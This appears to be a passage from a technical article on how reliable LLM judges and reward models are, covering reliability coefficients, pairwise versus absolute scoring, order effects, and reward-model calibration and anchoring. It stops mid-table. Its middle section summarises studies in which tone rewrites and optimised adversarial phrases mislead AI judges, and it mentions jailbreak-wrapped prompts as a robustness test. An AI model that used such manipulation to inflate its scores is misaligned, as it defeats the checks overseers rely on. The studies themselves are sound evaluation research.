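KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total scores)

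where K is the number of items. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A reader who took 0.52 for the judge's reliability would have to give a perfect scorer the same low mark. The value is low because Zhu put the claims into the answers largely at random, so an answer that contained one claim was only slightly more likely to contain another.

The match is partly a coincidence. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Instead, its errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent. The 180 answers also cover just 13 questions, so a difference of 0.05 between the judge and the perfect scorer remains possible.

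Zhu's simulations don't depend on that coincidence. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. In another pair of simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge that erred on 10% of verdicts and 0.457 for one that erred on 20%, because the second judged a more varied set of answers.

For pass marks, Zhu calculated Phi(lambda) and Livingston-Lewis accuracy. The latter comes from a family of methods that estimate the reliability of pass and fail decisions from a single test. Breyer and Lewis (1994), in *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores*, describe a related index, which estimates how often candidates would get the same outcome on two alternate forms of a test. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often the outcome matches the one that a candidate's true score would give, where the true score is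 the share of a much larger set of possible items that the candidate would get right. The results for passing an answer with at least four, five, six or seven claims were:

| Claims needed | Judge's actual accuracy | Phi(lambda), judge | Phi(lambda), perfect scorer | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
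| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The judge made the right decision on 90% to 96% of the usable answers. Phi(lambda) is far lower, and even a scorer that makes no mistakes gets only 0.54 to 0.68, because Phi(lambda) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a share of correct decisions. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is a share of correct decisions, but it includes the risk that a different checklist would have changed the outcome. That risk matters to a test publisher who writes new questions every year, but not to an operator who wants to know whether the judge applied this year's checklist correctly.

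At the two lower pass marks, the judge gets a higher Phi(lambda) than the perfect scorer because it is too lenient. This error raises the average score by about half a claim, which moves the average away from those marks and so increases D.

The accuracy figures are somewhat too high because they leave out the 30 answers for which the judge gave no usable output. If those count as wrong decisions, accuracy at the five-claim mark falls from 0.93 to 0.80. This lower accuracy doesn't resolve the problem with the coefficients, which concerns the values a perfect scorer gets.

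### Why a cut-off of 0.7 does not work

All the reliability coefficients so far have the variance of the candidates in both the numerator and the denominator, so a more varied set of candidates raises them without any change in the judge. In the example with an interaction variance of 1, the generalizability coefficient is 0.80 if the candidate variance is 4. The same rater gets 0.50 if the candidate variance is 1, which would be typical of a set of similar answers. Test theorists have long known this effect as range restriction. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a generalizability coefficient of only 0.60 for its panel of AI judges on one safety measure. It attributes this to nearly all the tested models scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement among the judges.

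Zhu raises the same objection to the 0.7 cut-off in Choi and colleagues' item response theory study. They varied the prompt, and Zhu credits them with coming closest to measuring the judge's own contribution. But marginal reliability is still a ratio that increases with the spread of quality among the responses, so a value below 0.7 can't establish that a model lacks the capability to judge.

The study's own results support this objection. When Choi and colleagues had the models rate how natural a chat reply sounded on a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, marginal reliability rose from a range of 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, with GPT-4o rising from 0.57 to 0.95. A model that lacked a fundamental capability would be unlikely to gain it from two extra points on the scale. In slides for the ICML machine-learning conference, Choi and colleagues recommend adjusting the rating scale when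 reliability is low. Their figures are more useful for comparing judges on the same responses, although Zhu's clustered errors are a reason for caution even then.

### Varying the judge or its prompt

The distinction between relative and absolute error still applies, but nobody can estimate a judge's severity component from one judge with one prompt, because the data then contain only one severity, which has no variance. Without correct verdicts to compare against, an operator has to vary the judge or its instructions to estimate severity.

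Zhu proposes a study in which one judge scores 210 responses under three wordings of the same instruction. Rerunning a single wording isn't enough, because a judge that gives the same scores on every rerun would get a perfect coefficient of 1 even if every new wording changed its scores. Zhu simulated such a judge, and the three-wording design gave an average Phi of 0.87 and showed the effect of wording as a separate variance component.

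In other simulations from the same set, Phi averaged 0.92 when the wording had no effect on severity and 0.72 when it had a large effect. The generalizability coefficient, which is relative, is about 0.92 in both cases because a harsher wording lowers all responses' scores together. That shift matters when the pass mark is fixed. But if the operator set the mark using the judge's own scores, the mark already reflects the judge's severity, and absolute error becomes a problem only when the judge or the wording changes.

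Three wordings are too few to estimate Phi precisely. In the simulations of the perfectly repeatable judge, Phi ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of studies. More wordings would narrow that range. It also helps to report errors in points, as in the table of Sunkavalli's results, because the standard error of measurement is relatively insensitive to which group takes the test, as Lee and Harris note. An operator can compare an error of 98 points directly with an essay's distance from the pass mark, but can't do that with a coefficient of 0.60.

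## Is pairwise comparison or absolute scoring harder to mislead?

The people or models that write responses sometimes try to fool the judge, unlike an operator who changes the judge or its prompt. Their chances depend on whether the judge compares two responses or scores each one alone. Two studies tested both formats and reached opposite conclusions. In one, a change of tone misled pairwise comparison about four times as often as absolute scoring. In the other, a short phrase optimised against the judge raised absolute scores almost to the maximum but hardly affected comparisons. Both results are credible, because the two manipulations probably change the score by very different amounts.

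### Changes of tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer a judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and asked the judge again. They instructed o3-mini not to change any factual claims, including wrong ones. For example, one answer gives the number of passengers who boarded a bus as 15 instead of 38, and its assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". A flip means that the judge now prefers the rewritten answer.

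The four judges were a small and a large model from each of two open families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For a comparison, the judge saw the pair in both orders and chose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined the probabilities from the two orders. For absolute scoring, it rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the score was the average of the seven possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. The flip rates were as follows, with pairwise comparison first and absolute scoring second:

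| Judge | More assertive | More long-winded | More flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% / 9.5% | 31.0% / 8.0% | 34.0% / 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% / 7.0% | 39.0% / 12.0% | 32.0% / 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% / 11.0% | 35.5% / 9.0% | 37.5% / 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% / 8.5% | 35.2% / 8.0% | 36.0% / 10.2% |
| Average | 35.5% / 9.0% | 35.2% / 9.3% | 34.9% / 9.7% |

The lowest flip rate for pairwise comparison is more than double the highest for absolute scoring. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama flipped more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen flipped less often than its smaller version.

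The three averages for comparisons are suspiciously similar, given how different the three styles are. Part of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. Some of the MT-Bench answers come from weak early models such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have improved their prose whatever the style. The study has no control in which o3-mini rewrites an answer without adding one of the three styles, so 35% probably overstates the effect of tone. The rewriting can't easily explain the difference between the formats, though, because the judges saw the same kind of rewrite in both.

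Another test by Tripathi and colleagues avoids the problem by asking the judge only about formatting. Each prompt has three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or including a certain keyword, and a program can check whether an answer follows them. They paired an answer that followed all three with one that broke some of them, then made the worse answer more assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy with absolute scores hardly changed.

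### Optimised phrases

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) tested a more deliberate attack in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* They optimised a short phrase against the judge, separately for pairwise comparison and absolute scoring, and attached it to one response at a time, leaving the others unchanged. The judge was Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model that is now very old. It judged 16 summaries of each news article and six replies to each dialogue.

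| Task and criterion | Absolute score (out of 5) | Average rank by score | Chance of winning a comparison | Average rank by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.5 → 1.03 | 50% → 51.3% | 8.5 → 7.96 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.5 → 1.71 | 50% → 57.1% | 8.5 → 6.32 |
| Dialogue, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.5 → 1.07 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.5 → 3.16 |

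The attack moved nearly any summary to first place among the 16 when the model gave absolute scores. When the same model compared summaries in pairs, an attacked summary rose about half a place for overall quality and two places for consistency.

Flan-T5's poor accuracy at absolute scoring doesn't seem to fully explain why that format was easier to mislead. On the overall quality of summaries, its absolute scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, while its comparisons reached 0.55. But on dialogues the two formats were about equally accurate (0.36 and 0.39), and absolute scoring was still far easier to mislead.

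Raina and colleagues also suggested that pairwise comparison may resist attack because their judge saw each pair in both orders, so a successful phrase had to make it answer "the first" in one order and "the second" in the other. To test this, they kept the attacked summary in the same position throughout. Its average rank improved to about 6 in the first position and 7 in the second, still far from the top. Having to work in both orders therefore explains at most a small part of the resistance.

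The attack also depended on the judge. When the researchers tried the phrase for overall summary quality on other models, it raised the average absolute score from 3.74 to 4.44 with Llama 2 but lowered it from 3.76 to 3.52 with GPT-3.5. The phrases for dialogues transferred better to other models. Attacks that change the tone don't need to be tailored to the judge, since the same three rewriting instructions worked on all four judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested.

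### The two results on a common scale

Flip rates and ranks measure different things, but one can be roughly converted to the other. A summary with an average rank of 8.5 has an average of 7.5 rivals ahead of it. When the phrase improves that rank to 7.96, 6.96 rivals remain ahead, so the phrase has moved the summary ahead of 7% of the rivals that used to beat it. A flip likewise means that the rewritten answer has overtaken one that used to beat it.

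| Rivals overtaken | Pairwise comparison | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | 26–43% | 7–12% |
| Optimised phrase | 7–29% | 91% to almost 100% |

The conversion ignores differences between the models and tasks, and Raina and colleagues ranked responses by their average chance of winning instead of counting wins. Even so, the studies' results for comparisons are fairly similar. Their results differ more for absolute scoring, which was misled by almost all of the optimised phrases but not by most changes of tone.

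The most likely reason absolute scoring is easier to mislead is that the attack raises scores by much more than the systems differ. Before the attack, the average scores of the 16 summarisation systems all lay between 3.61 and 3.79. The attack phrase for overall quality added about one point, more than five times that range. An attacker who can raise any response close to the top of the scale doesn't need to know anything about its rivals. In a pairwise comparison, there is no top score to aim for, and the phrase has to make a response look better than whichever rival the judge sees next to it.

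### What a coarse scale hides

A more confident tone probably moves the score much less, and a coarse scale can limit the effect of a small change. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for two answers are 5.45 and 5.55, and the system rounds them to 5 and 6. If a rewrite raises the weaker answer's score by 0.2, to 5.65, it rounds to 6, which produces a tie rather than reversing the preference. The weaker answer would need an unrounded score of at least 6.5 to win.

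Even a small change in score can decide a pairwise comparison between two equally scored answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 0.2 to one answer's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A system that takes the more probable verdict will then always pick that answer.

Tripathi and colleagues' figures on ties seem to support this explanation. They gave the judges pairs of equally good answers, both of which followed every formatting instruction, with one rewritten in a new style. Absolute scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of these pairs, and pairwise comparison on only 2% to 7%.

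These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The paper defines an absolute tie as identical scores, but probability-weighted averages are almost never identical unless they are rounded, and the paper gives no rounding rule. If the researchers rounded to whole numbers, some tied answers may have differed by nearly a full point. The answers were also all correct, so each deserved the maximum score of 7, and a bias in favour of assertive answers can't raise a score that is already at the maximum.

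The low rate of pairwise ties also depends on the counting rule. In this study, the researchers counted a comparison as a tie only if the tie option won after they combined both orders. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) instead count a pair as tied when the judge's verdict changes with the order. By that rule, their six judges tied between 16% and 78% of pairs. The same rule would probably have turned some of the 35% of flips in this study into ties.

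A coarse scale hides small real improvements as well as small biases. If a revision makes an answer 0.2 points better, rounding will usually hide the gain, so some developers use pairwise comparisons to break ties in best-of-n selection.

But coarseness can't be the whole explanation. In the formatting test, absolute scoring remained accurate when the worse answer broke an instruction and had an assertive tone. A scale that hid all small differences would have hidden some of the broken instructions too. Judges seem to give tone less weight when they see one answer at a time. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that putting two answers side by side amplifies unimportant differences. A direct test would be to repeat the experiment with the same judges on 7-point and 100-point scales. If absolute scoring kept its advantage on the 100-point scale, rounding would not be the main cause.

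### Order effects and cycles

Comparisons also have two weaknesses that absolute scores can't have. The verdict may depend on which response the judge sees first, and the verdicts may form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no response is best. In a knockout tournament between these three, the one that sits out the first round always wins, so the result depends on the schedule.

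Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called Sage that measures both weaknesses without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. The two measures are:

- Intra-pair instability, the share of pairs for which the two orders give conflicting verdicts.
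- Weak total order violation, the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version of the test, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. Here are the results for three of the 13 judges and for a group of human annotators, who judged a sample of 50 questions:

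| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the 13 judges on both versions. Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people and are not quite comparable.

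Some of the instability is random variation between runs. Feng and colleagues estimate that a verdict differs from the judge's usual one at most 3% of the time. Each pair involves two verdicts, so this variation could make about 6% of pairs unstable. That would account for most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability on the easy version but only a quarter of it on the hard one.

The second measure mostly counts order effects again, and very little of it comes from cycles or inconsistent ties. Whenever the two orders conflict, at least one of the two verdicts has to change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the orders conflict on 25% of 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, which accounts for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, the same calculation gives at least 6.54 of the 6.70 changes.

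Brocai and Becker also found that cycles are rare. They tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on school reading passages and student essays. When they counted order reversals as ties, no set of three texts formed a strict cycle. In 4% to 29% of sets, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This isn't necessarily an error, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Studies that report higher rates of intransitivity often include ties. Tripathi and colleagues, for instance, found rates of 7.6% and 10.8% for two Llama 3 models, but they counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, including ties between A and C.

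Order effects are therefore the more serious problem, and they mostly affect close pairs. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that human raters placed furthest apart and for 66% of the closest ones. Judging each pair in both orders stops anyone from exploiting the order, though it leaves many close pairs without a winner. Fixing the criteria in advance helps a little. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, the share of unstable pairs fell by 16%.

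Sage does not manipulate the answers, but Feng and colleagues also ran the same 13 judges on adversarial pairs from an older benchmark, LLMBar, in which one answer is correct and the other only looks appealing. Judges with more unstable pairs on the easy version of Sage also chose the wrong answer more often (rank correlation 0.80). This suggests that newer, steadier judges are harder to mislead in comparisons, although general ability could explain both their stability and their resistance to being misled. The result doesn't show whether they would do better or worse with absolute scores.

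### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

Yagubyan reran comparisons of well-matched answers and also had the same two judges score each answer alone. After 50 scorings of each answer, the average gap between the answers in a pair was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the judges usually picked a winner when they compared the answers.

These results can both be true, because a side-by-side comparison may reveal a difference too small to affect the judge's scores. The scores also varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.19 is hard to tell from zero even after averaging 50 scores, and a single score per answer would be useless for separating such pairs.

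Feng and colleagues measured how often the answer with the higher score also won the comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the best of their 13 judges on this measure, the rate was 78% on the easy version of Sage and 42% on the hard one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge in comparisons, it was 69% and 33%. Random choices would agree half the time if every pair had a clear winner under both methods, so the lower rates on the hard version suggest that many answers had equal scores or that many comparisons had no stable winner. Outright reversals may be much less common.

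Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested how much of the disagreement comes from the scale. With scores from 1 to 5, the scores and comparisons of four older judges conflicted on 23% to 37% of pairs. This count includes pairs that tied in one format and not in the other. The researchers then switched to a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores by their probabilities. Conflicts fell to between 15% and 29%:

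| Judge | Five-point scale | Finer, probability-weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The finer scores removed 19% to 36% of the conflicts, depending on the judge. Coarse scoring therefore causes part of the gap between the formats, but most of the gap remains with finer scores.

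### Choosing a format

Absolute scoring is safer when authors can change a response's tone, length or politeness, or when somebody else controls the order in which responses appear. It had a low flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment on tone, but they counted only reversals of preference, so they would have missed a rewrite that raised an answer above a pass mark without raising it above its rival.

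Pairwise comparison is safer than absolute scoring when an attacker can optimise text against the judge or a similar model. It should also cancel out anything that affects both responses equally, such as a confident tone that a model has learned to use in all its answers.

Operators could use both formats and have a person check the pairs on which the two formats disagree. This is practical only if the candidates clearly differ in quality. On close pairs, even GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons fail to agree 58% of the time when nobody is trying to mislead it, so most of the pairs sent for checking would be false alarms.

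## What does a reward model's score mean on its own?

The LLM judges in those experiments had a scale in their prompt, so a score of 5 out of 7 had at least a rough meaning. A reward model also scores each response alone, but it usually learns to do so from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Those comparisons show which response is better and, over many examples, by how much, but not how high the scores should be.

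### Why training leaves the level open

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a strength, which is a positive number. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. A neural network can also output negative numbers, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes each strength as e^score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(score of A) gives the logistic formula introduced earlier, which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

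In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions that make this a model of human judgement. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value, then picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the chance of picking A follows that formula exactly. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, but the chance still depends only on the difference between the scores.

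Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen response beats rejected response), and this probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model could have a different arbitrary offset for every prompt and still fit its training data equally well.

Here are two prompts with two responses each, assuming that annotators chose the first response both times:

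| | Scores | Chance that the first response wins | Training loss | Responses over a cut of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.1 and 2.4 | 67% | 0.40 | both |
| Prompt B | −0.5 and −1.9 | 80% | 0.22 | neither |
| Prompt B with 4 added | 3.5 and 2.1 | 80% | 0.22 | both |

Adding 4 to the scores of both of prompt B's responses lifts them over the cutoff, and comparing responses to the same prompt can't show whether the original or the shifted scores are right. If only the top two responses in the whole pool are kept, the shift also replaces one of prompt A's responses with one of prompt B's.

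*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, states the same result as a formal proposition. It recommends evaluating reward models by their accuracy on new comparisons, their calibration and their results in use, and it advises against reading a raw score as a measure of absolute value.

### How much the level means in practice

The training objective doesn't determine the level of a reward model's scores on a given prompt, but that level isn't necessarily random. The same network scores every prompt, so whatever it has learned to reward on one prompt, such as a complete answer, will tend to raise scores on others too.

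Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how useful the level is. They had six open reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. The kept responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, versus 2.83 for a random selection. They then removed the level by subtracting from each score the average score that the same model gave to twelve other responses to that prompt. This preserves the ranking within every prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses and lowered the average rating of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

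Three of the six models were trained on comparisons and three on ratings. Only ratings directly train a model to learn the level, but removing the level reduced performance more for the comparison-trained models (by 0.15 to 0.33 points) than for the rating-trained ones (by 0.07 to 0.15). So a higher level is some evidence of better responses, even when training doesn't anchor it.

The score is still a poor basis for a fixed cutoff. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the six models, the same cutoff kept 26% to 35% of the other half and 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2, up to twice the intended share. Some of that increase may reflect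 better responses, since the responses in the two datasets come from different sources.

### Two kinds of calibration

Researchers call a reward model calibrated in two senses. Preference calibration means that score differences match how often people prefer one response to another. Among pairs whose scores differ by 1.4, for example, the higher-scoring response should win about 80% of the time. Acceptability calibration means that a score matches the chance that a response is good enough. If a model gives each response in a group a 0.8 chance of being correct, 80% of them should be correct. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't affect preference calibration, but it can ruin acceptability calibration.

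Preference calibration depends on the spread of the scores, which also affects training. Doubling every score preserves every ranking, but it turns a difference of 0.7 into 1.4, which raises the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response from 67% to 80%. At most one of those predictions can match how often people choose that response.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured a version of preference calibration on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find the best of four responses. They calculated each response's chance of being the best by dividing its strength by the sum of all four strengths. Then they sorted these predictions into bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that were actually the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect,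 so a leaderboard score can't replace a separate check of calibration.

The correlation was strongest on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and weakest on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a small slip can make the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. The benchmark labels one response as the best, so these results show whether models are overconfident about that label, but not whether their probabilities match how much people disagree about which response is best.

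Even perfect preference calibration holds only on average. Suppose a judge predicts 70% for two equally common kinds of pairs, and people actually prefer the first response 60% of the time in one kind and 80% in the other. The judge is calibrated overall but wrong about each kind. If a developer uses it only on the 60% kind, its predictions will be 10 points too high. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows formally that calibration doesn't rule out bias, and that choosing which pairs to label can introduce bias where there was none.

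Acceptability calibration is easier to measure for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Some of these scores estimate the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer, and researchers can check the estimate by having a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting the successes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success. They overestimated it more when a weaker language model wrote the solutions and when the problems were harder, such as those from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero.

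Large overestimates and underestimates can average out to zero error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore uses the squared error, along with a version that counts only overestimates. Counting overestimates separately is useful when solutions must reach a cutoff score, because an overestimate can let a wrong solution through, while an underestimate can exclude a right one.

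Process reward models usually learn from steps with labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", so their scores have a reference point that Bradley-Terry scores lack. The scores can still be wrong, because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to complete the same half-finished solution correctly, and no single score can match both models' chances of success.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends that anyone using a Bradley-Terry model as a safety filter first add a calibration layer that converts its scores into probabilities. But a layer that receives only the score can't correct the offsets between prompts. If a score of 2.1 belongs to a good answer on one prompt and a bad answer on another, the layer has to give both the same probability.

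### Ways to anchor the scores

To set the level, developers need training data whose predicted probabilities change when the level does. The table shows three predictions for the earlier example, before and after adding 4 points. The last row assumes that annotators may also reject both responses, and that rejecting both has a score of 0.

| Prediction | Original scores | 4 added to prompt B | 4 added to both prompts |
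|---|---|---|---|
| B's first response beats B's second | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A's second response beats B's first | 95% | 25% | 95% |
| An annotator rejects both of B's responses | 57% | 2% | 2% |

Comparisons within a prompt can't detect either shift. Comparisons across prompts detect a shift that affects only prompt B, and rejections detect both.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving annotators the option to reject every response, known as an outside option in economists' models of choice. The chance that an annotator picks response i becomes

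P(i) = e^(score of i) / (1 + the sum of e^score over all the responses)

The 1 is e^0, the strength of the outside option. A positive score now means an annotator who saw only that response would accept it more than half the time.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews with simulated annotators. A small language model continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined whether each continuation was positive enough to be acceptable. When the system picked the best of 32 continuations and accepted it if its score was above 0, it made 210 false acceptances. A stricter version made 63, or 70% fewer.

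Both versions used a reward model with an outside option, so the option alone didn't cause the reduction. The stricter version generated the continuations in two batches of 16 and used higher cuts of 0.60 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second. When the cut stayed at 0, the same two batches produced 225 false acceptances.

The cutoff has to rise with the number of responses because the highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate. Suppose every response to a difficult prompt is bad, but each has a 5% chance of scoring above 0 by mistake. The best of 16 will then score above 0 about 56% of the time. Rho and Lee raise the cutoff until the best of n responses is no more likely to exceed it than a single response is to exceed 0.

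With the higher cuts, false rejections of good continuations also rose from 74 to 548, and the number of accepted continuations fell from 1,749 to 1,116. The share of accepted continuations that were unacceptable fell from 12% to 6%, so the error rate in what users see would fall by about half, not by 70%.

The anchor at 0 also depends on how developers handle the data. If they discard half of the cases in which annotators rejected everything, all scores rise by log 2, or about 0.69. Rankings stay the same, but the shift is nearly as large as the strictest cut in the experiment. Real annotators may also disagree about what is acceptable and expect more on some prompts than on others. A score of 0 therefore marks the point of acceptability for a particular prompt, and the quality this represents can differ between prompts.

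Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, avoid the level altogether. Their system generates responses to a prompt one at a time and stops once one is good enough. They rejected a fixed cut because median scores varied greatly across 100 prompts, even with the same reward model. Instead, they estimate the 99th percentile of the scores for each prompt, κ, and convert a score v into an acceptance rate:

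acceptance rate = 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), with a maximum of 1

A response at the 99th percentile gets a rate of 1, and one that scores one point lower gets 0.54. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt raises v and κ by the same amount, so the rate stays the same. For target rates of 0.75 and above, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n to reach the same average rate.

The system has to estimate the 99th percentile from relatively few responses, by assuming that the upper half of the strengths follows an exponential distribution. A more serious limitation is that every prompt has a 99th percentile, even if all the responses to it are wrong or dangerous, so the method can determine when to stop generating but not whether the result is acceptable. It also discards any information in the level of the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that discarding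 this information would be a mistake when selecting responses across prompts.

Sun and colleagues change the comparisons instead. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, so they also trained reward models on comparisons across prompts. They used 40,000 comparisons of each type and tested the models by having them pick the best of 500 responses. Training across prompts generally led to better picks, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should mislabel fewer pairs.

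This test used best-of-n, which ignores the level of the scores, so it doesn't show how well a fixed cutoff would work. It also used another reward model in place of human annotators, and that model's own level may be arbitrary. People might find it hard to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre bug fix. Even if annotators compared responses across prompts perfectly, adding the same constant to all of the model's scores wouldn't change any comparison, so an operator would still need some responses of known quality to choose a cutoff.

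Human ratings can set both the overall level of a reward model's scores and the differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses, with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%). But when the models selected the top 30% of responses across prompts, those with the term chose responses rated 0.12 points higher. They also beat models trained with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, by 0.11 points, so the benefit came from the correct ratings and not just from the extra term. A developer who compared these models only by ranking accuracy would choose the worse one for this task.

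### Testing a model without an anchor

If a reward model has no anchor, a change in its scores may be meaningless. In the example, adding 4 to the scores for prompt B gives a mean absolute change of 2 points over the four responses, which is large given that the original scores ranged from −1.9 to 3.1, but the preference probabilities within each prompt and the best response to each prompt stay the same. With a fixed cut of 2, however, half of the outcomes change, because the arbitrary offset moves rejected responses above the cut.

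As before, we can split each score change into a shared part and an individual deviation, but a robustness test has to calculate the shared part separately for each prompt. If a quota is filled from a pool of responses to different prompts, a shift common to all prompts doesn't affect which responses are selected, but a shift that differs between prompts can.

Retraining can change how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, as well as the level of its scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their models with the same settings, the new versions ranked only 81% to 85% of within-prompt pairs in the same order as the originals. Checking these rankings would not reveal a change in level, so an operator who uses a fixed cutoff also needs to rescore responses that people have already marked as acceptable or unacceptable.

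## Which property of a reward model matters in training?

Researchers usually test a reward model's robustness by checking whether it still prefers the better of two responses after a harmless change. This test suits a system that only has to pick the best response. Training also depends on the gaps between scores, which can shrink even when the order of every pair stays the same.

### Testing the order

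The standard test starts from RewardBench, an older benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed these items in 28 ways that should leave the better response better, then measured how far accuracy fell. The changes are of three kinds:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as adding quotation marks around the text or appending "and true is true" several times.
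- Naturalistic changes imitate the noise in real inputs, including paraphrases, typing errors, mistakes in transcribed speech, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets.
- Targeted changes apply to one subject. Examples are renaming the variables in a program, swapping the format of the final answers to a mathematics problem, and wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked open models on RewardBench. Here are the accuracies of three of them before and after some of the changes, where random guessing would score 50%:

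| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
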